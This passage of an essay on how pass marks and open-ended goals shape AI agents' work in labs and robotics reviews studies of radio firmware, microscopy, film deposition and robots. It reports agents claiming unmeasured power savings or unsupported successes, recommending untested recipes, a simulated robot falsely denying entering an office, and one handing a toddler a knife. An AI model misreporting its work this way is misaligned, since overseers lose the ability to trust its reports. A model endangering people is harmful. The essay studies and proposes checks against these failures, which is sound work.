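A locked specification can still have a test that is too easy. LoopHIL's checks used a laboratory radio that tolerates larger timing errors than the commercial receiver, so a link could pass every check and still not deliver its packets. Shah and colleagues therefore graded completion separately. The harness is meant to let an agent report success only after it passes every check, but four runs ended in unsupported claims, presumably because the agent still wrote its own results file.

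Only the LoopHIL runs had the lock, and they also had all the other aids, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would have lowered its standard without the lock.

### How much feedback the agent sees

A client who withholds the final test from the agent must still decide how much to tell it about the result. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) varied how much agents were told across 420 runs. The agents wrote firmware, the software built into a device, for five control tasks. The study did not test agents on real instruments, since both the microchip and the equipment it controlled were simulated.

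In the simplest task, the firmware fills a tank. It must switch the pump on when the level is below 30 and off when it is above 80, and leave the pump as it is in between. It must also switch the pump off if the sensor has been silent for more than a second. A hidden test decided whether the firmware passed, and every hidden check corresponded to a requirement in the task description. The agents worked under four levels of feedback:

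- **One shot:** one submission, with no test tools provided.
- **Own tests:** one submission, but the agent could build, run and test the firmware first.
- **Verdict:** repeated submissions, with only pass or fail after each.
- **Details:** repeated submissions, with an account of what failed.

| Runs passed | One shot | Own tests | Verdict | Details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 of 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
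| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 of 15 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 of 15 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 of 15 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Three smaller Qwen models | 2 of 45 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| All models | 37 of 105 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

The written requirements were the same at every level. Letting agents test their own work added only two passes to the total, and GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse with its own tests than without them. Stating the requirements as clear numbers did not ensure that the agents checked all of them. An agent can easily write a test that covers the obvious cases, such as a nearly empty and a nearly full tank, but omits the middle range or a sensor that sends no data. Its firmware can then pass that test and fail the client's.

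Verdicts and details helped more, but agents that received them could also resubmit, so the gain may come partly from extra attempts. Agents were unlikely to pass by luck because the simulated equipment behaved identically every time, unlike a real instrument with noisy readings. With 15 runs per model and level, García-Carrasco and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 45 percentage points or more, so small changes within a row mean little.

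### A microscope tip judged by eye

Some laboratory tasks have no agreed numerical test. A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip across a surface and uses a tiny electric current to map individual atoms. The image depends on the shape of the tip's end, which nobody can see directly. Operators try to fix a bad tip by applying voltage pulses or touching it to the surface, but they cannot predict whether a given attempt will help. In one run, a pulse made the tip worse and a second, identical pulse sharpened it.

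Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, trained agents to prepare the microscope's tip. They counted a tip as ready for measurement if it produced a clear image of the regular grid of atoms in the sample. The agent judged the image and decided when to report that it had finished, and a human expert checked the image afterwards. Two agents that received only a starting prompt prepared acceptable tips, one in 71 minutes and the other in 116.

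The researchers also calculated a score from each image. A regular grid of atoms produces sharp peaks in the image's Fourier transform, which shows how strongly each repeating pattern is present. The score averages the height of four expected peaks above their background:

BraggZ = ¼ Σ (Sᵢ − B) / D

Here Sᵢ is the strength of peak i, B is the median background, and D measures how much the background varies. Cheng and colleagues say that the score is not a threshold for accepting a tip.

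The score might have worked as a pass mark in this small sample. The tips that the expert accepted scored between 79.5 and 295.4, and every other tip scored 46.0 or less, so any pass mark between 46 and 79.5 would have matched the expert's verdicts. But nobody knew those limits beforehand. A researcher who had set the mark at 100 after seeing the tip that scored 295.4 would have rejected a good tip whose image had a strong background. The expert also took the score into account when judging the tips, which partly explains the agreement.

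The outside judge was needed at least once. The researchers deliberately bent one tip without telling the agent, and the agent at first reported that the image showed the atomic grid. The operator rejected the claim. The agent then tried every procedure available to it and stopped without success. The operator also tried and could not get a fully resolved image.

A clear image also requires a clean surface, so this test doesn't measure the tip alone. In another run, an agent worked for 222 minutes, found no clean area and suggested replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead rotated the sample holder to expose a new region, and the agent reported success 29 minutes later after one mild adjustment to the tip. Cheng and colleagues think the tip may already have been nearly good enough. A numerical pass mark on the same image would also have rejected the tip.

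### What counted as success in the A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had a numerical test for success, but a long dispute still followed. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe how its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Machine-learning programs proposed the recipes and interpreted the patterns. The laboratory tried recipes for each target until the target made up more than 50% of the product or the recipes ran out. The original paper claimed 41 successes from 58 targets in 17 days and described the materials as novel.

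Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab's authors had classed as full successes:

| Error | Products affected |
| --- | --- |
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly | 18 |
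| The authors had replaced the predicted structure with a different one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The third error concerned how metal atoms are arranged in the crystal. In many predicted materials, each metal had its own fixed positions, whereas in the known versions two metals share the same positions at random. An ordered version of Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, should produce an extra diffraction peak near 21°. The measured pattern had no such peak and matched a familiar mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in the same proportions. The A-Lab team counted this as a success because they accepted disordered versions of their targets.

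Leeman and colleagues also objected to the 50% threshold. Chemists normally need a nearly pure sample to establish that a material is new, since a chemical analysis of a mixture gives only the average composition. A poor fit also leaves the impurities unidentified, so nobody can tell whether the target exceeds 50%. By their count, the target made up less than half of the product in seven of the original 41 successes.

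Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied formally in *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026. They wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked this work, which confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper therefore reports 36 successes from 57 targets, and "inorganic" replaces "novel" in its title. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.

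The correction concedes the main point about novelty. It also answers part of the objection about poor fits, because the new analysis checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern as well as the target did. But it still counts a disordered version as the target, which was the most common objection. The corrected paper also accepts a product if the pattern can be fitted only with the target included, and warns that many samples contain prominent by-products. This test for the target's presence is easier to pass than the laboratory's original 50% mark.

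I think the critics were right about the test. The "more than 50%" threshold measured how much of the powder was the target, but it was harder to establish whether the target had been made at all. The number made the criterion look more precise than it was. The specification also wasn't fixed, since the researchers could switch to a disordered structure when the predicted one fitted badly. A better criterion would have stated beforehand whether a disordered version was acceptable and required evidence that no combination of known compounds explained the pattern equally well.

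### The missing open-ended group

None of these studies gave some agents a pass mark and others an open-ended version of the same task. Comparing the mirror task with the microscope-tip task doesn't isolate the effect of a pass mark, because the two differ in equipment, training and difficulty.

The mirror study may not show how an agent behaves when it knows its pass mark. Penkov and colleagues' list of what they gave the agent includes the target period but not the 3% threshold. The agent set its own range of 6.78 to 6.92 nm, about 1% either side of the target, and corrected the recipe again after run 4 had passed. It might have done the same if told to get as close to 6.85 nm as possible.

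Shah and colleagues came closest to comparing the two kinds of goal when they added an open-ended goal to a task that kept its thresholds. They repeated the hardest radio task and asked the agents to reduce the tag's power use once the link worked, without saying by how much. With LoopHIL, the number of models that completed the task fell from five of six to one, while with the ordinary software it rose from one to two. The researchers attribute the fall to the shared time limit and to power-saving changes that upset the tag's timing. In three runs the agent reported power figures it had never measured, and in another it reported a reduction when power use had risen.

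An extra goal can evidently interfere with a task that has a clear pass mark. This result doesn't show that the goal's vagueness caused the interference, since a numerical power target would also have required extra work.

A proper control group would be cheap on this equipment. The experimenter could delete the pass criteria from the prompt, keep the independent grading and run all the tasks again. A run in the ordinary software took a median of 286 seconds and cost $0.39, so 24 more would take about two hours and cost about ten dollars. The experimenter could then compare how often agents completed the task, how often they made unsupported claims, and how long they kept working after the link met the criteria. Agents sometimes kept working even when the prompt included the criteria. On the hardest task with LoopHIL, Claude Opus 5.5 met the thresholds early and then spent about 20 more minutes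 improving the link.

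## Robot and laboratory studies: agents that decide for themselves when to stop

Unlike the agents in the radio study, some agents have no threshold and must decide when a result is good enough. Recent studies of film growth, robot practice and everyday requests show where such agents stop and what they report, but none ran the same task with and without a threshold.

### Deciding when a film has saturated

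Atomic layer deposition builds a film in cycles. In each cycle, the machine lets in a precursor gas, which reacts with the surface until no reactive sites remain, and then flushes out the excess. A second gas, the coreactant, prepares the surface for the next cycle. Because each reaction stops by itself, every sufficiently long dose adds the same thickness. A shorter dose leaves gaps in the layer, and a dose longer than necessary wastes gas and time.

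*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models on ALD process* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested whether agents using OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and GPT-5 could find good doses in a simulated reactor. The prompt specified doses "large enough to be saturated but not too long", but set no threshold for how close to saturation they had to be and no limit on experiments. After each round, the model received all the measurements so far and either requested more experiments or ended the run by declaring the process optimised.

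That decision is hard because growth levels off gradually. If the coreactant dose is long, a precursor dose of t seconds gives a growth per cycle of

G(t) = G₀ (1 − e^(−kt))

where G₀ is the saturated growth and k is the speed of the reaction. One of the simulated precursors had a k of 1 per second, so a dose of 3 seconds gives 95% of the saturated growth and a dose of 4.6 seconds gives 99%. An agent could defend either as "saturated".

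Each model had ten runs per process for each of two first guesses, across five processes. The first guess was either 0.2 seconds for both gases or 2 seconds for both. The table shows the average and standard deviation across runs for two of the processes.

| Process and first guess | Model | Experiments | Total dose time | Share of saturated growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, 0.2 s | o3 | 13 ± 5 | 2.2 ± 0.4 s | 97 ± 2% |
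| Fast, 0.2 s | GPT-5 | 11 ± 3 | 2.0 ± 0.3 s | 97 ± 2% |
| Fast, 2 s | o3 | 9 ± 3 | 3.2 ± 0.9 s | 99 ± 1% |
| Fast, 2 s | GPT-5 | 4.7 ± 1.1 | 3.6 ± 0.7 s | 99 ± 1% |
| Slow, 0.2 s | o3 | 26 ± 6 | 6.8 ± 1.5 s | 92 ± 8% |
| Slow, 0.2 s | GPT-5 | 18 ± 5 | 5.6 ± 1.2 s | 86 ± 11% |
| Slow, 2 s | o3 | 10 ± 2 | 10.1 ± 1.4 s | 99 ± 1% |
| Slow, 2 s | GPT-5 | 8 ± 2 | 10.2 ± 1.2 s | 99 ± 1% |

On the slow process, agents that started from 0.2 seconds used more than twice as many experiments as those that started from 2 seconds, but stopped at worse recipes. Perhaps an agent that has already seen growth rise steeply mistakes the last few gains for a plateau. The agents stopped too early, like those that delivered failing fits to Frochte and Schmidt, yet they reported success in 199 of the 200 runs.

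Half the recipes came within about 2% of saturation, but about a quarter of o3's recipes fell short by 5% or more. Yanguas-Gil considers the chosen doses somewhat too short, especially for research, where speed matters less than in a factory.

Differences in dose time between runs had little effect on film thickness. With a slow precursor and a fast coreactant, o3's precursor dose varied by 0.6 seconds around an average of 3.8 seconds, but growth varied by only one percentage point because it barely changes with dose in that range. A more serious problem is that some agents never tested the recipe they recommended, including in three of ten o3 runs on the fast process and in four of ten in another set.

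Some agents also received a hint about the saturated growth to expect, which is close to a target without a tolerance. The hint cut the average number of experiments from 21 to 16 on the process with a slow precursor and a fast coreactant, when the agents had no first guess. The growth they accepted rose only from 96% to 97% of saturation, which could easily be chance. The hint seems to have helped the agents search more efficiently without making them stricter about when to stop.

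In a further test, the simulated film also grew steadily for as long as the precursor flowed, so no dose could saturate it. The prompt allowed agents to conclude that a process was not self-limiting, but they did so in only 14 of 30 runs. Agents that tried longer doses were more likely to reach the correct conclusion. At the weakest setting, an extra second of precursor added only about 5% of a normal cycle's growth, which an agent can easily mistake for the last stage of saturation.

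### A pass mark for saturation

A client could have set a numerical criterion for this task without knowing the saturated growth. Doubling the dose multiplies the growth by

G(2t)/G(t) = (1 − e^(−2kt)) / (1 − e^(−kt)) = 1 + e^(−kt)

The increase, e^(−kt), is also the fraction by which the original dose fell short of saturation, so if doubling the dose raises growth by 2%, the original recipe was 2% short. The client could accept a recipe only if doubling either dose raises growth by at most 2%. With the slow precursor, the shortest dose that passes is 3.9 seconds. To rule out needlessly long doses, the client could also require that half the dose fail the same test.

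This criterion would also identify the process that never saturates, because doubling the precursor dose raises growth by at least 5% even at the weakest setting. It would require the agent to measure its final recipe too.

The test requires at least two extra experiments, one for each gas. A real reactor would need more, because measurement noise of 1% would make a 2% limit hard to check from a single reading, and the agent would have to average several. The equation is also exact only for a reaction with a single speed. No study has tested whether agents given such a criterion stop at better recipes.

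### Describing an unknown process

Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, asked their agents only to describe how an unknown system works, without even the goal of finding a good recipe. The first system was a parlour game about an alien market that sells only items whose names contain neither p nor m. The agent proposed items, learned whether it could buy them, and tried to work out the rule.

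When the agents chose how many items to try, GPT-5 did best of the five models, but it made far more attempts than the others. The other models tried a few items, found a rule that fitted them, and stopped. Many agents began with "apple", and some then "confirmed" that the market rejects words with a double p.

Results improved markedly when the prompt required a set number of attempts, from 5 to 90. The new prompt also told agents to keep refining their hypothesis and to admit when they didn't know the answer, so the required number may not explain all the improvement.

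The client can't easily choose the right number, because it depends on the rule the agent is looking for. About 32% of common English words contain p or m, but only 1.3% contain z. If z were the forbidden letter, an agent that tried 20 random words would have a 77% chance of seeing no refusals.

The second system was a simulated deposition reactor with invented chemicals. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro controlled the reactor and received only its pressure and the mass of material deposited. They consistently used less reactor time than the researchers offered, and no change to the prompt made them use all of it. The researchers eventually used a program that repeatedly prompted the agents to continue until they had used 90% of the time.

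More reactor time did not always help. In one version, full growth required heating a chemical from 300 to 550 K and supplying it for at least 40 seconds. With 3,600 seconds of reactor time, the agent settled for a process with very little growth in every run, and doubling the time made no difference. The researchers then told the agent that a single layer usually weighs 10 to 50 nanograms per square centimetre. In one of the next three runs, the agent found the full reaction. In another, it heated the reactor until a chemical decomposed and wrongly described the growth as atomic layer deposition. In the third, it stayed with the low-growth process.

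Three runs can't establish much, but the likely explanation is that the reference value gave the agent a reason to question its low growth. The agent still didn't have to reach that value or any other particular result.

In three runs with four chemicals and an easier reactor, the agent explored different possibilities. In the first, it found a way to deposit a film and a way to block its growth, but it used the etching chemical only for cleaning and did not recognise etching as a process. In the second, it found deposition, etching and blocking, but never tried supplying two chemicals at once. In the third, it concentrated on etching and did not describe the deposition cycle. A client who received only one of these reports would have an incomplete account of the reactor and could not tell from the instruction which parts were missing.

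### Robots that practise until they pass

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a demanding pass mark but no limit on trials. The prompt set the pass mark at "a 100% success rate over each window of 50 consecutive episodes". The agents used up to eight two-armed robot stations to improve policies for tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. They could use any method, including hand-written rules, imitation of demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

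The agents also wrote the programs that detected success, using a few minutes of recorded successes and failures that people supplied. For pin insertion, the code combined the pin's alignment in the camera image, the height of the gripper and the contact force. For fastening a zip tie, it checked two camera views, because a strap can appear to pass through the head from one angle when it doesn't. The second view guards against the mistake that human judges made with the simulated claw.

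The agents could not change a finished detector during policy training, so they couldn't relax the test when the task proved difficult. But they trained the policies on the detector's results, so training would reinforce any movement that it wrongly counted as a success. Having a person check a sample of the successes would reduce this risk.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on the real robots, counting an episode as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If the eight tries were independent, a policy with a 44% chance of success on each would still reach 99%. They are not independent, because the robot can respond to its previous failure, and the researchers deliberately count recovery as part of the skill. A client whose part would break on a failed attempt needs the success rate for a single try.

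The window of 50 episodes also gives weaker assurance than it seems to, because the agent can keep trying until it passes. The coating test's run of three good plates has the same weakness. A policy with a constant 95% success rate takes about 240 episodes on average to produce 50 successes in a row.

The researchers measured the agents' hardware use but did not cap it. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for the T-shaped block from about five hours to two, but raised the total from 5 robot-hours to 16. For pin insertion, the time fell from more than 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes. The robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or summarised each other's work, and they were idle more of the time in larger teams. Language-model use grew faster than the number of robots. A client who wants the result quickly would therefore set a different budget from one who wants to reduce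 wear on the robots.

Demanding 100% also meant extra work for small gains. In one pin-insertion run, a change to the training method raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while two later changes added 0.9 and 1.3. A client who needed only 95% might have stopped before them. A clear target also does not guarantee success. Three coding agents all solved the block task in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot.

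### Fetching a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) gave people the looser goal of getting a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Eight Anthropic researchers with little robotics experience worked in two randomly chosen teams for a day, and only one team could use Claude. The organisers divided the work into eight tasks and timed them. The team with Claude completed seven and the other team six, but neither got the robot to retrieve the ball autonomously.

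The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects such as a controller that accepted commands in ordinary language. Anthropic says some of this code was arguably a distraction, but notes that exploration often leads to innovation when teams aren't competing.

The same team also defined one of its own targets too narrowly. Its ball was green, so it trained a detector to find green balls. The detector worked in testing but at first failed when the ball lay on the robot's home base, which was green artificial grass. The team would have found the problem earlier by testing the detector on the grass.

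The most dangerous moment came when the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. The command had an exact speed and duration but no limit on how close the robot could come to people or furniture.

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without human help. They ran three trials, timed each task, and judged success qualitatively. A researcher approved each move to the next task, so the agent did not decide alone when it had finished. On average, it completed five tasks in 12 minutes, compared with 264 minutes for the human team that had used Claude. The difference is large enough to be convincing even with three trials.

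Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball autonomously. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but lacked the control to bring it back. A numerical criterion, such as the ball stopping on the grass in eight of ten attempts, would make progress easier to measure, though it would not have supplied the missing skill. A future model's score of five out of ten would be easier to compare with this result than a report that its control was "somewhat better".

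### Everyday requests to a simulated robot

Household tasks are harder to reduce to a few measurements. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when they read a description of the situation and answered in text, but they did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected it had gone in.

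The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures don't estimate how often a robot would behave this way in a home. They are also only two examples from 30 combinations of model and scenario, and probably among the more striking. The contrast with the text answers is more informative because it shows that a model can give the right answer about a situation and still act wrongly in it.

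Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. If that explains the incident with the knife, a more exact instruction would probably do little to prevent it. A client could require the robot to keep blades at least two metres from any child, but the robot would still have to recognise the blade and the child. A separate safety program to enforce the distance would need to recognise them too, so it would be harder to build than the voltage limits in the graphene experiments, where the software only had to compare two numbers.

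The false denials are different, because the models at least suspected the truth. The robot's recorded positions and a floor plan would show whether it had entered the office. Checking the model's report against them would expose a false denial, and a model told about the check might report more honestly. The check wouldn't keep the robot out of the office, but a limit on the robot's position, enforced outside the model, could.

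### Criteria the agent cannot check

An agent with clear conditions for success can also fail because it misperceives the scene. In *AgenticLab* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026), models controlled a real robot arm that sorted three to seven objects into bins. Before and after each action, the model checked camera images to decide whether the required conditions held. If they did not, it tried again or made a new plan.

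Each system ran 20 trials. Gemini 3 Flash completed 75% of its trials, while GPT-5.2 with a separate object detector completed none. Guo and colleagues found that models that almost never succeeded were often wrong about what had just happened, for example reporting that the gripper was empty after it had picked up the object.

These errors add up because the agent repeats the check so often. Sorting three objects takes six checks. If each is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is

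0.9⁶ = 53%

At 50% accuracy, it is under 2%. A force sensor or a second camera might help a model that can't detect whether the object is in the gripper, but a stricter definition of "picked up" would not.

The table applies this distinction to failures from several of the studies.

| Failure | Criterion that might have helped | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film doses too short | Growth rises by at most 2% when either dose doubles | A sufficiently precise growth measurement |
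| Rule based on a few words | A minimum number of attempts | Some idea of how rare the effect is |
| Robot charging at a table | A minimum distance from obstacles | A reliable distance sensor |
| Ball knocked off course | None; a score would only measure progress | Better control of the robot |
| Knife brought to a toddler | A minimum distance between blades and children | Recognising both |
| False denial of entering an office | Agreement between the report and the position record | An accurate record outside the model's control |
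| Object in the gripper reported missing | A grip-force reading above a set value | A sensor that can feel the object |

### The case for open-ended instructions

Clients can set targets only for things they already know to look for. In the reactor with four invented chemicals, an agent told to deposit a film of a given thickness could have stopped as soon as it had one. It would have had no reason to discover that another combination removes material or that one chemical blocks further growth. Werbrouck and colleagues argue that exploration without a fixed objective could also produce scientific databases that are less biased towards successful experiments than the published literature is. They cite a 2015 book in which Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that pursuing an ambitious objective directly can prevent people from reaching it, because the necessary intermediate steps often look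 unrelated to the goal.

Open-ended goals can also lead to better results than the client thought to require. The agent that made X-ray mirrors apparently did not know that its pass mark was 3%, and it made a more accurate mirror after it had passed.

Unforeseen conditions are another reason to leave an agent some freedom. In the first phase of Project Fetch, the team without Claude rejected the easiest of several ways to connect to the robot after reading incorrect claims online. Detailed instructions written beforehand could have contained the same mistake. In the second phase, Opus 4.7 chose between the methods itself and quickly found the best one.

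Leaving the method open makes a task harder, but only slightly for stronger models. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes a test in which some requests named the chemicals, as in "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water", and others named only the material, as in "Grow ten cycles of alumina". Nine models averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the first kind and 0.82 on the second. The older GPT-3.5 fell from 0.80 to 0.39, but o3 fell only from 1.00 to 0.96. Both kinds of request specified an exact number of cycles, so the test does not measure the effect of leaving out a pass mark.

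The strongest argument for open-ended objectives is that nobody can list every requirement in advance. Suppose a household robot sees an elderly man walking unsteadily towards the bathroom. It could take his arm, follow at a distance, or call someone. The right choice depends on how likely he is to fall, how much he values his privacy and what he has asked for before. A rule that the robot always stay within a metre would prevent some falls but make him miserable every day. An instruction such as "help him, but respect his privacy" lets the robot weigh these considerations.

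The text answers in the study by Bhamidipaty and colleagues give this argument some support, since the models nearly always responded well without a complete list of rules. Their behaviour with the simulated robot shows the risk of instructions that rely on the agent's judgement, because that judgement depends on what the agent notices.

An open-ended task can have tests for individual claims. A client who asks an agent to explore a reactor can require it to repeat every reported reaction and to double the doses before calling any growth self-limiting. The agent that mistook decomposition for atomic layer deposition would have failed the dose test, because growth from decomposition continues for as long as the gas flows.
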